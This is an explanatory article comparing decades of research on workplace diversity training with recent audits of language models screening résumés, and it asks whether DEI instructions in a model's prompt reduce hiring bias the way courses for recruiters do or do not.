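# Diversity training for employers and DEI instructions for language models: do they reduce hiring bias in the same way?

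## How hiring bias is measured in people and in language models

Hiring bias is a difference in how an employer treats equally qualified applicants from different groups, such as Black and White applicants, or people with and without a disability. Employers have long tried to reduce it by training their staff. Many now also use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to screen résumés, and these models can be biased too. To reduce bias in screening, a firm can send its recruiters on a diversity course, add a paragraph about diversity to the model's instructions, or do both. Researchers have studied the courses for decades, with mixed results, but have studied the added paragraphs for only a few years. The question is whether the results of diversity training help predict how the added paragraph will affect bias.

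Diversity training is instruction for employees that aims to reduce prejudice and discrimination and improve relations between groups. It ranges from short online modules to workshops lasting several days. Much of it is now called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) training. Diversity means the mix of groups in an organisation, equity means fair treatment that accounts for the different obstacles people face, and inclusion means that everyone can take a full part. Disability justice has a more political origin. It is a set of ten principles written by disabled artists and activists in the American group Sins Invalid, based on the view that ableism (prejudice and discrimination against disabled people) is closely connected with racism and other forms of oppression. It therefore goes much further than a rule against penalising applicants for a disability.

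Surveys give only a rough idea of how common AI screening is. In a 2026 poll of 1,000 US hiring managers by the résumé company Resume Genius, 79% said their companies use AI somewhere in recruitment, and 35% said they use it to screen or rank applications (Bramwell, *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment*). *The State of AI in HR 2026*, by SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, gives a lower overall figure, with 46% of organisations expecting to use AI for any HR task that year. Both surveys count all kinds of AI, so the share of employers that screen with a language model is probably smaller. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

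### The résumé audit

Ordinary hiring records are rarely enough to tell whether an employer discriminates, because two applicants who look alike in a researcher's data may look quite different to the employer, who has read their applications. Researchers avoid this problem with a résumé audit, which economists call a correspondence experiment. They write fictitious résumés, randomly assign each one a sign of group membership, such as a name, use them to apply for real jobs and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a difference in replies too large to be chance must come from the name.

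In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Most advertisements received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one of each kind. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. This difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the increase in callbacks from eight extra years of work experience. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it did not test how employers treat the many Black applicants without distinctively Black names.

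*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger audit, with more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days, a gap of about 2.1 points. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

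The main human baseline for disability comes from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), a working paper published in a journal in 2023, combined 306 experiments with over 900,000 applications in total. It divides the minority group's callback rate by the majority group's, so a ratio of 0.75 means 25% fewer callbacks for the minority group. *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups*, a 2025 overview of this research from IZA World of Labor, reports that disabled applicants receive 41% fewer positive replies on average, compared with 29% fewer for race or ethnicity. The reduction was 46% for physical disabilities such as blindness and 38% for mental ones such as autism or past depression.

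The disability figure is less certain than the one for race. Relatively few of the pooled experiments dealt with disability, and the working paper's estimate of 44% fewer replies had a margin of error from about 10% to 65%. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter and Chatzitheochari, 2025) reviewed 69 experiments and also found clear differences in callbacks, but their size varied widely. Unlike experiments that vary applicants' names, those on disability may also count some legitimate rejections as bias. Researchers try to choose jobs that the disability would not affect, but an advertisement may leave out a relevant duty. IZA World of Labor warns that the average could be too high for this reason.

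A 41% penalty means that applicants with a disability get 41% fewer callbacks, not that their callback rate is 41 percentage points lower. If employers call back 10% of applicants without a disability, they call back 5.9% of those with one, a gap of 4.1 points. If they call back 50% of applicants without a disability, the gap is 20.5 points. The two big American audits of race found gaps of similar size in points (3.2 and 2.1), but White names brought 50% more callbacks in the older audit and only about 9% more in the newer one, because employers called back a far larger share of all applicants in the newer audit.

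### The selection gap

A selection gap is the percentage-point difference between the rates at which a recruiter or a model selects otherwise equal candidates from two groups. Suppose a researcher submits 100 pairs of résumés. Both résumés in each pair show the same qualifications, but one has a White name and the other a Black name.

| Outcome for the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both candidates selected | 15 |
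| Neither candidate selected | 75 |
| Only the White-named candidate selected | 7 |
| Only the Black-named candidate selected | 3 |

The selection rate is 22% for White names (15 plus 7) and 18% for Black names (15 plus 3), so the gap is 4 points. The gap comes only from the pairs with differing decisions, because the 15 pairs in which both candidates succeed add equally to each group's successes and the 75 in which both fail add nothing to either. If a more generous recruiter accepted both candidates in 60 pairs and rejected both in 30, with the other 10 unchanged, the rates would be 67% and 63%, and the gap would still be 4 points. In general, if *b* pairs favour one group, *c* pairs favour the other and there are *n* pairs in all, the gap in points is 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*.

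This is also why audits need to be large. The result in the example depends on only ten pairs, and a split of 7 to 3 could easily be luck. The usual check is McNemar's test, which computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) and compares the result with 3.84, a value that chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty. A split of 7 to 3 gives 0.9, far below that threshold. With 1,000 pairs and a split of 70 to 30, the gap is still 4 points, but the test gives 15.2 and luck is no longer a plausible explanation.

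Real employers show the same pattern. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers treated White and Black names equally for about 88% of the advertisements they answered, mostly because nobody received a call. Employers favoured the White names for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black names for 3.5%, and the whole racial gap came from the imbalance between those two groups.

A gap of zero can therefore mean that group membership never changes a decision, or that it changes many decisions in both directions, as with gender in the audit by Kline and colleagues. Less bias means a gap closer to zero, whichever group the gap favours. A measure over-corrects if it replaces a gap against a group with one in its favour. For example, if a firm's gap moves from 4 points against Black candidates to 4 points in their favour, the bias is as large as before.

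### How a language model screens

A language model is a program that continues a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on very large amounts of text. To screen an applicant, an employer's software gives the model a single input containing the job description, the résumé and a request for a verdict, which may be a yes or no, a score or a ranking of several candidates.

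The audit by Gao and colleagues uses the simplest method. They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. They did this with each model for 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, selected only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The researchers describe this as larger than the human gap, which they put at 1.6 points, but it is about the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues give as their main result.

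None of the 13 newer models had a statistically significant gap in favour of White names. Nine had a significant gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names, although two of these gaps were no longer significant after correction for the number of models tested. So a firm that wants to make its model fairer to Black candidates may be starting with no gap, or with one that already favours them, and it needs to measure this before writing any instruction.

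Models are in some ways easier to audit than people. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, so Kline and colleagues varied the work histories and waited a day or two between pairs of applications. When a model handles each request separately, earlier requests don't affect its answer, so the researcher can resubmit the same résumé and change only the name. But this measures only the model's answer to a prompt, which in actual use usually goes to a person who may overrule it. The field audits measured whether real employers chose to contact applicants.

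The measured bias can change with the kind of judgment a model is asked to make. Ten of the twelve newer models that Gao and colleagues tested on gender selected women more often than men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to estimate a salary, and on average all five gave estimates roughly 1% to 3% higher for the male version of the same professional record. Part of that difference came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives such as "decisive" and the female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic". When the researchers made the wording identical and had the model act as an ordinary recruiter, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models they checked.

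If a model must rank one of two résumés first and cannot declare a tie, it has to favor one candidate in every pair. A candidate who loses 60 to 40 over 100 trials against an equally qualified rival faces a gap of 20 percentage points, even if the same model would have said yes to both every time when asked for a yes or no. Large gaps in ranking experiments are therefore not comparable with the gaps of 2 or 3 points in callback audits.

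### Custom instructions

Custom instructions are written directions that a model receives with each task. The most common form is the system prompt, which the employer writes once and the software places before every job description and résumé. The model processes the prompt with the rest of the input, and it can affect the answer as any other part of the input can. It does not change the model's weights, so deleting it removes its effect on later applicants. Changing the weights requires fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples.

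Some research uses the word "training" both for courses given to employers and for instructions given to language models. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, write of training a version of GPT-4 on DEI and disability justice, and they tested whether this reduced its bias against disabled applicants. They used OpenAI's tool for building customised chatbots to describe the behaviour they wanted, and the tool turned the conversation into a paragraph of instructions. This did not change GPT-4's weights, so the word "training" makes the procedure sound more like a course for recruiters than it is.

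With a DEI instruction, an employer tells the model to hold or apply certain values, such as "Review each application with a commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion, and recognise the strengths that disabled candidates bring." With a neutrality instruction, the employer tells it to disregard group membership or not to discriminate, such as "Judge each candidate on qualifications alone, and ignore race, sex and disability." The same prompt can include both. A model that followed the neutrality instruction perfectly would have a selection gap of zero. The DEI instruction sets no target for the gap and does not specify how much weight a commitment to diversity should carry against a stronger degree or a longer work history. A model could therefore comply by dropping an unfair penalty, or by giving disabled candidates an advantage over others with the same qualifications.

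## What diversity training has changed in firms

American employers began teaching their staff about prejudice in the 1960s. The first courses were race-relations workshops in federal agencies, and by the end of 1971 the Social Security Administration had trained 50,000 employees, according to the sociologists Kalev and Dobbin in *Does Diversity Training Increase Corporate Diversity*, an undated working paper. In the 1980s trainers began calling the courses diversity training and presenting them as good for business. By 2005, 65% of large firms offered diversity training. But Dobbin and Kalev (2018) write in *Why Doesn't Diversity Training Work* that hundreds of studies going back to the 1930s suggest such training "doesn't reduce bias, alter behavior, or change the workplace."

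Other researchers have pooled studies of diversity training and found that on average it works. The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as success. A recruiter who attends a workshop on disability may enjoy it, remember the facts and agree more strongly that firms should hire disabled people, but still reject the same applicants as before. Researchers therefore separate four outcomes: how trainees liked the course, what they learned, what attitudes they report and what they do at work. Only the last can change who gets a job. When people use at work what they learned in training, researchers call it "training transfer". They measure it far less often than the other outcomes because it is easier to arrange a questionnaire at the end of a session than to get access to a firm's later decisions.

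### What trainees learn and how long it lasts

*A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, 2016) is the broadest summary of the research. It combined 260 samples with 29,407 participants and found an overall effect of Hedges' *g* = 0.38. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained people (or of the same people before and after a course), divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means that the average trained person scores higher than about 65% of untrained people, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

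The average hides large differences between outcomes.

| Outcome | Typical measure | *g* | Samples | Over the following months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Rating of the course or trainer | 0.61 | 12 | Faded |
| Knowledge | Test on cultural differences | 0.57 | 104 | Lasted or grew |
| Behaviour and skills | Self-report, answers to a scenario, or an observer's rating | 0.48 | 93 | May have faded |
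| Attitudes | Questionnaire about other groups | 0.30 | 229 | Faded |

Courses meant to reduce prejudice had their smallest effect on attitudes, and that effect shrank with time. Bezrukova and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that everyday reminders such as news stories and conversations help people retain what they learned but can also push their attitudes back to where they were.

The effect on attitudes declined slowly, by about 0.009 per month. At that rate, an initial effect of 0.30 would fall to about 0.19 after a year. But this estimate comes from comparing studies with shorter and longer follow-ups, and on average researchers took their measurements less than a month after the course ended. There is therefore much less evidence about lasting effects than the total of 260 samples suggests.

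The evidence also comes mostly from students, who made up 198 of the samples. The typical course lasted 28 hours, far longer than the hour or two that many firms allow. The behaviour category includes what people said they intended to do, so an effect of 0.48 doesn't mean that employees treated colleagues or applicants differently.

Journals may also prefer to publish successes. When the researchers applied a standard correction for this, they estimated that 75 studies were missing, and the overall effect fell from 0.38 to 0.20. However, the unpublished studies they had collected showed a slightly larger effect (0.41) than the published ones (0.36). Weak study designs don't seem to explain the result either, because the randomised experiments showed an effect of 0.44. Training therefore seems to have some benefit on average, but mostly for knowledge and answers on questionnaires.

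### Behaviour on the job

*The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Workplace Learning*, included only studies of employees that measured behaviour at work at least a week after the training. The search found 4,853 articles, but only 12 studies qualified. The pooled effect was *g* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.11 to 0.47.

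Nine of the 12 studies behind this effect relied entirely on employees' reports of their own behaviour, and their average effect was 0.40. The two that used other measures averaged -0.04, and the remaining study combined both kinds of measure. An employee who has just taken a course on inclusion knows which answers sound good, and may be more likely to forget the times she didn't follow the advice than the times she did. The gap between 0.40 and -0.04 is too large to put down to chance, so the overall figure of 0.29 probably overstates the change in behaviour.

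However, two studies are too few to show that the true effect is zero. The trial by Chang and colleagues, described below, tested a voluntary online course lasting about an hour. Sanchez and Medkik (2004) studied a compulsory course for managers in county government. Co-workers' ratings a year later suggested that the managers treated people from other cultures worse after training. The managers had not entered the course at random, and some saw it as a punishment for past misconduct, although every supervisor had to attend. The two courses were so different that an average of their effects describes neither well. The average does show that self-reports are no substitute for records of what employees did.

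The small number of studies also makes it hard to tell whether voluntary training works better than mandatory training. Voluntary training had an average effect of 0.25 in seven studies and mandatory training 0.09 in three, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.37). The interval for mandatory training runs from -0.27 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with anything from moderate harm to moderate benefit.

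Courses in which trainees set goals or planned specific actions had a significantly larger average effect (0.44) than the rest (0.10). The advice to include a plan is sensible, but part of the difference may come from how researchers measured behaviour, because both studies that avoided self-reports altogether tested courses without such planning. Twelve studies are too few to separate the two explanations.

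The evidence has improved slowly. *A systematic review of diversity, equity, and inclusion and antiracism training studies* (Wang, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) found 23 published evaluations from 2000 to 2022. Most tested a single session, and only 13% used random assignment.

### A trial with a placebo course

Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019), in *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, combined random assignment with records of real decisions at a large global company. The company invited 10,983 salaried employees to take a new course on "inclusive leadership". It strongly encouraged attendance but did not require it, and 3,016 people in 63 countries began the course. About 62% were men and 39% worked in the United States.

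The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three online courses. One covered gender bias, and another covered bias more generally, including race, age and sexual orientation. Both explained how stereotypes arise and affect decisions at work, gave participants their results from a test of how strongly they associated gender with careers, and had them practise ways to overcome stereotyping. The third was a placebo course of the same length and format, which covered active listening and making colleagues feel safe to speak up but did not mention bias. Because all participants had volunteered and taken a course, any difference between the groups must come from the content on bias. The two bias courses had similar effects, so the researchers combined them for the main results.

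In a survey at the end of the hour, participants who had taken a bias course expressed more support for women, by about 0.15 standard deviations, and were more willing to admit that they were as prone to gender stereotypes as other people. They also chose more inclusive responses to hypothetical situations at work. The gains in support and in inclusive responses came from employees outside the United States. American employees, whose support for women was already higher, changed little on either measure.

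The company then ran three programmes with no visible link to the training, and the researchers recorded what participants did. The last began 14 weeks after enrolment closed, which was up to 20 weeks after an employee took the course.

Three weeks after enrolment closed, the company invited staff to name up to five colleagues to mentor informally over coffee. Training had no overall effect on the number of women they chose, but for every five American women who took a bias course, one additional woman received an invitation. Most of this increase came from women who used the programme to meet senior colleagues, so the course seems to have prompted them to seek help with their own careers more than to help others. Milkman told Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the researchers' business school, that the team had expected everyone to try to help women more, but "instead it was women trying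 to help themselves."

Three weeks later, the company asked employees to nominate excellent colleagues for recognition. Training again had no overall effect on how many women were nominated. Among American employees, it slightly increased nominations of people from racial minorities, but only because minority employees nominated more of them. The estimated effect on White employees' nominations was almost exactly zero.

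The last test resembled a résumé audit. The company emailed each employee a request to spend 15 minutes on the phone with a new recruit, randomly described as a man or a woman. The researchers compared how many employees volunteered in each case. Training had no significant effect overall, but among women employees it shifted the gap in volunteering rates towards the female recruit by about 13 percentage points.

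Of the three tests, only the phone test compared the treatment of men and women directly. More nominations for women show greater support for them, but not whether employees treat equally good men and women alike. Even the shift in the phone test would count as less bias only if the women employees had previously favoured male recruits.

Some of the subgroup results may also be due to chance. The researchers examined several outcomes in several groups, so a few results are likely to fall just inside the usual 5% threshold by chance. The evidence for the mentoring result among American women (*p* = 0.001) is much stronger than for the phone result among women employees (*p* = 0.047). The course did not consistently change the behaviour of men or White employees, the groups employers usually have in mind when they buy such training.

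The trial may slightly understate the course's effect, because all participants, including the placebo group, received weekly text messages for 12 weeks after the training, some of which asked whether they had used any inclusive strategies. The trial may also overstate the effect the course would have elsewhere, since the company already cared enough about inclusion to permit the experiment and only about 27% of invited employees took part. The researchers found no sign of a backlash, but the trial included no reluctant trainees.

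### Who becomes a manager

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, studied whether diversity programmes changed the make-up of management. They surveyed 708 private American workplaces about when each had adopted any of seven kinds of programme, and tracked their managers by race and sex from 1971 to 2002 using the staff reports that employers file with the government each year.

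The table shows the average change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group after a workplace adopted a programme, with other factors held constant. Odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | -7% | No clear change |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
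| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |

These are percentage changes from low starting points. The 27% increase raised Black women's share of managers from 1.4% to about 1.8%, and the 7% decrease after training lowered it from 1.7% to 1.6%.

The three programmes listed below training in the table all make someone responsible for results. An affirmative action plan sets yearly goals for employing women and minorities and usually puts a staff member in charge of them. A committee or a full-time diversity manager can check whether departments are making progress and, if not, ask why. Kalev and colleagues argue that without such a person, managers who are busy with production targets and budgets carry on as before. Training also worked better in workplaces that had one of these arrangements, though the improvement was clear only for White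 women.

These findings cover careers over three decades, which no trial has done, but they are weaker evidence of cause than a trial would be. Chang and colleagues assigned people to courses at random, so the groups differed only by chance, whereas employers in the 2006 study chose their own programmes. A new chief executive who cares about equality might set up a committee and also promote more Black women, and the committee would look effective even if it did nothing. A firm with a worsening record might buy training in response, and the training would look harmful.

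Kalev and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing each workplace with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. They also adjusted for national trends and for changes in factors such as firm size, lawsuits and the local labour market. They looked for signs that something had already changed two or three years before a firm adopted a programme, and repeated the analysis on adopters alone. The results held up. But statistical adjustment can only account for causes that researchers have thought of and can measure, whereas random assignment also balances the others.

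The share of women in management is also an indirect measure of bias, because it depends on who applies, who leaves and how many posts fall vacant, as well as on how fairly a firm judges its candidates. In a workplace with few vacancies, a course could make promotion decisions fairer but barely change this share.

### Voluntary and compulsory attendance

Kalev and Dobbin later returned to the same survey, with 805 workplaces and more ethnic groups, to ask why training did so poorly. They suspected that the problem was making managers attend, as about 80% of the firms that trained their managers did. After compulsory training, the odds that a manager was a Black woman fell by about 9%, and the odds for Asian American women fell by 7%. After voluntary training, the odds rose by 16% for Black men, 9% for Hispanic men, and about 15% for Asian American men and women. They did not rise significantly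 for White, Black or Hispanic women.

The content of the course also mattered. When firms required managers to attend training that dealt only with the law and fair procedures, the odds fell by 17% for White women and 13% for Black women, and rose by 13% for White men. With mandatory training about other cultures, the odds rose for White women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian American men, so compulsion alone can't explain the failures. Kalev and Dobbin argue that managers resist a course when they think its purpose is to keep the firm out of court, and accept it when it seems to serve the business. As evidence, they note that legal training did not have these harmful effects in firms with federal contracts, where managers could see diversity as a way to keep an important client.

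This explanation is plausible, but the data are observational and the researchers didn't measure what managers thought. Only about 50 workplaces had voluntary training for managers, and firms that make training voluntary may already have managers who care about diversity. The survey also recorded only the attendance rules in place in 2002, so a firm that had changed its policy could be counted in the wrong group.

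Evidence from individual trainees does not clearly favour voluntary courses. Bezrukova and colleagues found that trainees liked compulsory training less, but it had a larger effect on their behaviour and skills (0.63, against 0.42 for voluntary training). Most of the participants were students, who are used to required courses and may resent them less than managers would. Voluntary courses also tend to attract people who already support diversity, so they can miss those whose decisions most need to change. Together, these studies give employers no firm reason to expect that voluntary attendance will reduce hiring bias.

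### Why effects are weak, fade or reverse

The simplest explanation for fading is that people forget. Kalev and Dobbin cite an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2016), who tested eight exercises designed to reduce unconscious bias and a sham exercise that should have done nothing. All nine lowered bias scores on the test, and all the effects disappeared within a few days. Since even the sham worked, participants may have learned how to get a better score, in which case part of the effect that faded was never a change in bias.

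Forgetting is also a poor explanation for the long-term results of Bezrukova and colleagues, in which trainees kept their knowledge but the change in their attitudes faded. A refresher that repeats the facts would do little to restore that change.

Resentment could explain why training sometimes makes things worse. According to self-determination theory, people adopt a goal as their own when they feel they have chosen it, and resist when they feel controlled. Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht (2011) tested this by varying whether anti-prejudice material led participants to see the wish to control prejudice as their own or as a demand from outside, and concluded that such messages can increase prejudice as well as reduce it. In another laboratory study, by Kidder and colleagues (2004) and described by Kalev and Dobbin, students resisted a diversity programme more when told that its purpose was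 to avoid legal trouble than when told that it would help to manage a diverse workforce.

These experiments show that pressure can backfire, but not how often it does in firms. The county managers who saw their course as a punishment are a direct example from a workplace. The lack of backlash among the volunteers in the trial by Chang and colleagues also fits the theory, but the trial had no compulsory group, so it could not test it.

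People may also change their minds without changing what they do. In the trial by Chang and colleagues, attitudes improved most in groups that had been less supportive of women, while behaviour changed most in groups that had been more supportive. The researchers take this as a sign that change happens in stages. On this view, an hour-long course can improve a sceptic's attitude or prompt a supporter to act, but it is too short to bring a sceptic to act.

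The sceptics' attitudes may instead have barely changed. They answered the questions immediately after a course that had made the desirable answers fairly obvious, and the researchers accept that some may have given the answers they thought were wanted. A second survey several months later would have helped to show whether their attitudes had changed.

The remaining explanation is that a firm may buy training mainly to show that it has done something, known as symbolic compliance. Courts have given firms reason to do so. Kalev and colleagues note that employers cite diversity programmes in their legal defence and that judges often accept them as signs of good faith. Kalev and Dobbin cite a study of 502 court-approved class-action settlements from 2000 to 2008, 89% of which required diversity training. A firm can meet such a requirement without changing how it hires.

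A symbolic programme can also do harm. When Kaiser and colleagues (2013) told White people and men that an employer had diversity measures such as training, participants tended to assume that the workplace was fair, and they reacted harshly to claims of discrimination. If managers respond this way, a course could make real complaints harder to pursue. Kalev and Dobbin doubt that complacency is the main problem. They argue that it should affect every kind of training about equally, but legal and cultural courses had very different results in their data.

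### The case for training

Defenders of training reply that its poor reputation comes from poor courses. Bezrukova and colleagues found a larger effect when training was part of a wider set of diversity measures (0.57) than when it stood alone (0.36). The difference was larger for behaviour and skills (0.86 against 0.42), although the higher figure rests on 13 samples. Courses that taught both awareness and skills also did better than those that taught only awareness. Ten more hours of training went with an increase of only about 0.02 in the overall effect.

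These comparisons share a weakness with the studies of managers, because nobody assigned the different kinds of course at random. An organisation with several diversity measures may simply be more serious about diversity. Still, the comparisons fit the finding that training worked better where someone was responsible for results, and they suggest that studies of single sessions are a poor guide to what a well-designed programme could do.

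Chang and colleagues defend the training more modestly, as a cheap hour online that changed behaviour somewhat and did no visible harm. Employees may also learn from it what the company expects of them, though the trial did not measure this. Neither Chang nor Milkman thinks an hour of training is enough. Chang told Knowledge at Wharton that training might work as part of a larger effort, or if firms repeated it over a longer period. Milkman preferred to change how a company hires, promotes and mentors, partly because such changes don't depend on employees giving up their time.

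The most promising alternative to the single session is habit-breaking training, which treats bias as a habit that people can learn to notice and, with practice, replace with other responses. Devine and colleagues (2012) tested a 12-week version that combined several methods. Kalev and Dobbin, who are sceptical of most training, accept that it reduced bias and suggest that intensive, repeated training may work where brief exercises fail.

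Carnes and colleagues tested the method on academic staff at American universities in two trials, published in 2015 and 2023. They randomly assigned whole units, such as departments, to receive a workshop or not, which let colleagues attend together and support each other afterwards. Three months later, the staff reported how regularly they acted to promote equity or reduce bias. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* reports a pooled effect of 0.40, larger than the average for all 12 studies. But the confidence interval runs from -0.08 to 0.87, so the result is consistent with no effect, and the outcome is again self-reported.

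The strongest evidence for the method comes from Devine and colleagues (2017), who reported that a habit-breaking programme on gender bias led university departments in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine to hire more women. Hiring is a far more demanding test than a questionnaire, and the result counts against the claim that training never changes the workplace. It does not establish how the change came about. Departments may have judged the same applicants more fairly, which would narrow a selection gap against women. They may have persuaded more women to apply, which could leave the gap as it was. Or they may have begun to prefer a woman when two candidates were equally good, which could create a gap in the other direction.

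## Training given just before a hiring decision

A recruiter may take a diversity course months before filling a post, and the course may cover hiring only briefly. Some firms instead send managers a short message about diversity just before they open applications. This is the form of diversity training most like an instruction to a language model, because it is brief, concerns the task at hand and arrives when the decision is due. However, a manager can ignore the message, and one who reads it may still remember it at the next vacancy, whereas a model receives its instruction again with every résumé.

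### A seven-minute video for hiring managers

Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, tested a training message given just before a hiring decision at a telecommunications and engineering company with about 100,000 employees. The paper doesn't name the company, but Ericsson described the experiment on its blog in *What does it take to increase the diversity of our hires?* Iris Bohnet, one of the researchers, told Harvard Kennedy School that, as far as the team knew, this was the first field experiment in a company to show that diversity training can affect hiring.

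Nobody knew in advance which managers would have a vacancy, so the researchers randomly assigned all of the roughly 7,500 managers to one of three groups. In two of the groups, when the applications for a manager's vacancy were ready for review, the manager received an email from senior executives with a link to a short video. The third group received no email and hired as usual.

In the seven-minute diversity video, senior staff urged managers to consider a broad range of skills, write down which perspectives their team lacked, and ask of each applicant, "Does this person contribute to the diversity of the team?" They also asked managers to try to bring in someone from an underrepresented background. The second video had the same speakers and much of the same advice, but it presented different perspectives as a way to build an effective team and never mentioned diversity or inclusion.

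Watching was voluntary, and managers who choose to watch probably differ from those who don't, so the researchers included every vacancy whether or not its manager had watched. The analysis for women covers 10,433 vacancies from the second half of 2022. The company could not supply data on race, so the researchers looked instead at non-nationals, meaning applicants who were not citizens of the job's country. That analysis covers 7,759 vacancies, and the researchers had not registered it in advance.

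| Outcome for a vacancy | No video | Change with diversity video, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one woman shortlisted | 24.2% | +3.0 | 0.8 to 5.3 |
| Woman hired | 16.6% | +1.6 | about -0.3 to 3.5 |
| At least one non-national shortlisted | 20.1% | +2.7 | 0.4 to 5.1 |
| Non-national hired | 10.7% | +2.1 | 0.3 to 4.0 |
| At least one non-national woman shortlisted | 7.4% | +2.1 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
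| Non-national woman hired | 2.9% | +1.2 | 0.2 to 2.3 |

The interval for women hired was calculated from the estimate and its *p*-value of 0.100. The hiring rates are low partly because 29% of vacancies stayed unfilled, and these are counted as the manager hiring nobody from the group.

The video about effective teams had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, but its estimates for women (2.0 points for shortlisting and 1.1 for hiring) were not clearly different from those of the diversity video. The diversity video did clearly better only in the shortlisting of non-national women, so it is uncertain how much the explicit mention of diversity mattered. The experiment also did not separate the effects of the timing, the focus on hiring and the senior speakers.

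The main results depend on statistical adjustment. Without adjustment for the manager's characteristics and for the job's country, level and function, the rise in shortlisting women was 1.6 points rather than 3.0 and was not significant. The researchers had committed to the adjustment in advance, so they did not pick it to get a better result, and it corrects for chance differences between the groups. Still, a reader who saw only the *p*-value of 0.008 for shortlisting women would think the evidence was stronger than it is.

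It is also unclear how many managers watched the diversity video. The researchers estimated that it raised the chance of shortlisting a woman by 19.5 points among managers whom the software recorded as playing it. The estimate for all managers was 3.0 points, which implies that the software recorded a play for only about 15% of vacancies. An effect of almost 20 points would be remarkable for a seven-minute video, but the researchers warn that the software may have missed some viewers, in which case the effect on each viewer was smaller.

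### The claim that the company hired more women

The paper does not support Ericsson's claim that the experiment produced "a 13% increase in women hires." Its estimate for women hired is an increase of 1.6 percentage points on a base of 16.6%, or about 10%. If the video had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The paper does report a 13% increase, but in the shortlisting of non-nationals. Ericsson published its post in 2024, before the paper came out, so it may have used an earlier analysis or confused two results.

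The paper does not rule out that the video helped women get hired. The interval includes zero, but also a rise of 3.5 points, a fifth of the base rate. One possible reason the effect on shortlisting was clearer is that a manager can add a woman to a shortlist without dropping anyone, whereas only one person gets the job.

The business magazine Raconteur reported even larger numbers in *How behaviourally designed training leads to more diverse hiring*, with women 31% more likely to get a job after the training and non-nationals 51% more likely. These figures match the paper's results for the company's headquarters country, which had about 15% of the vacancies. There the diversity video raised the hiring of women by 5.8 points and of non-nationals by 10.6. In the other countries combined, the estimates were 0.8 and 0.6 points, and neither differed clearly from zero.

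Most of the measured effect on hiring came from the company's headquarters country. Arslan and colleagues suggest that the video worked better there because the country has relatively high gender equality, or because managers near the centre of a company are more likely to do what its leaders ask. The difference between the headquarters country and other countries is strong for non-nationals, but just short of significance for women (*p* = 0.055). An employer without similar conditions has little reason to expect the same effect as at headquarters.

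### Whether the choices became fairer

The experiment measured the make-up of the people chosen. It could not measure bias between equally qualified candidates, because the researchers did not send in matched résumés and had no measure of applicants' qualifications. The rise in women shortlisted could therefore mean that the selection gap narrowed or that a new one opened in women's favour. The same uncertainty applies to the university departments that hired more women after habit-breaking training.

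Women made up 22% of all applicants in the experiment and got 25.5% of the filled posts in the control group, so they had no obvious shortfall to correct. Non-nationals made up 35% of applicants but got only 18.9% of the filled posts in the control group. These comparisons are only rough evidence about bias, because some jobs attract far more applicants than others and the groups may have differed in qualifications. Some non-nationals may also not have had a work permit or spoken the local language.

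The video asked managers to count an applicant's contribution to diversity in the applicant's favour. Arslan and colleagues accept that managers may have changed how they weighed their criteria, or simply complied with a senior leader's request. Because it made this request, the video resembles a DEI instruction much more than a neutrality instruction.

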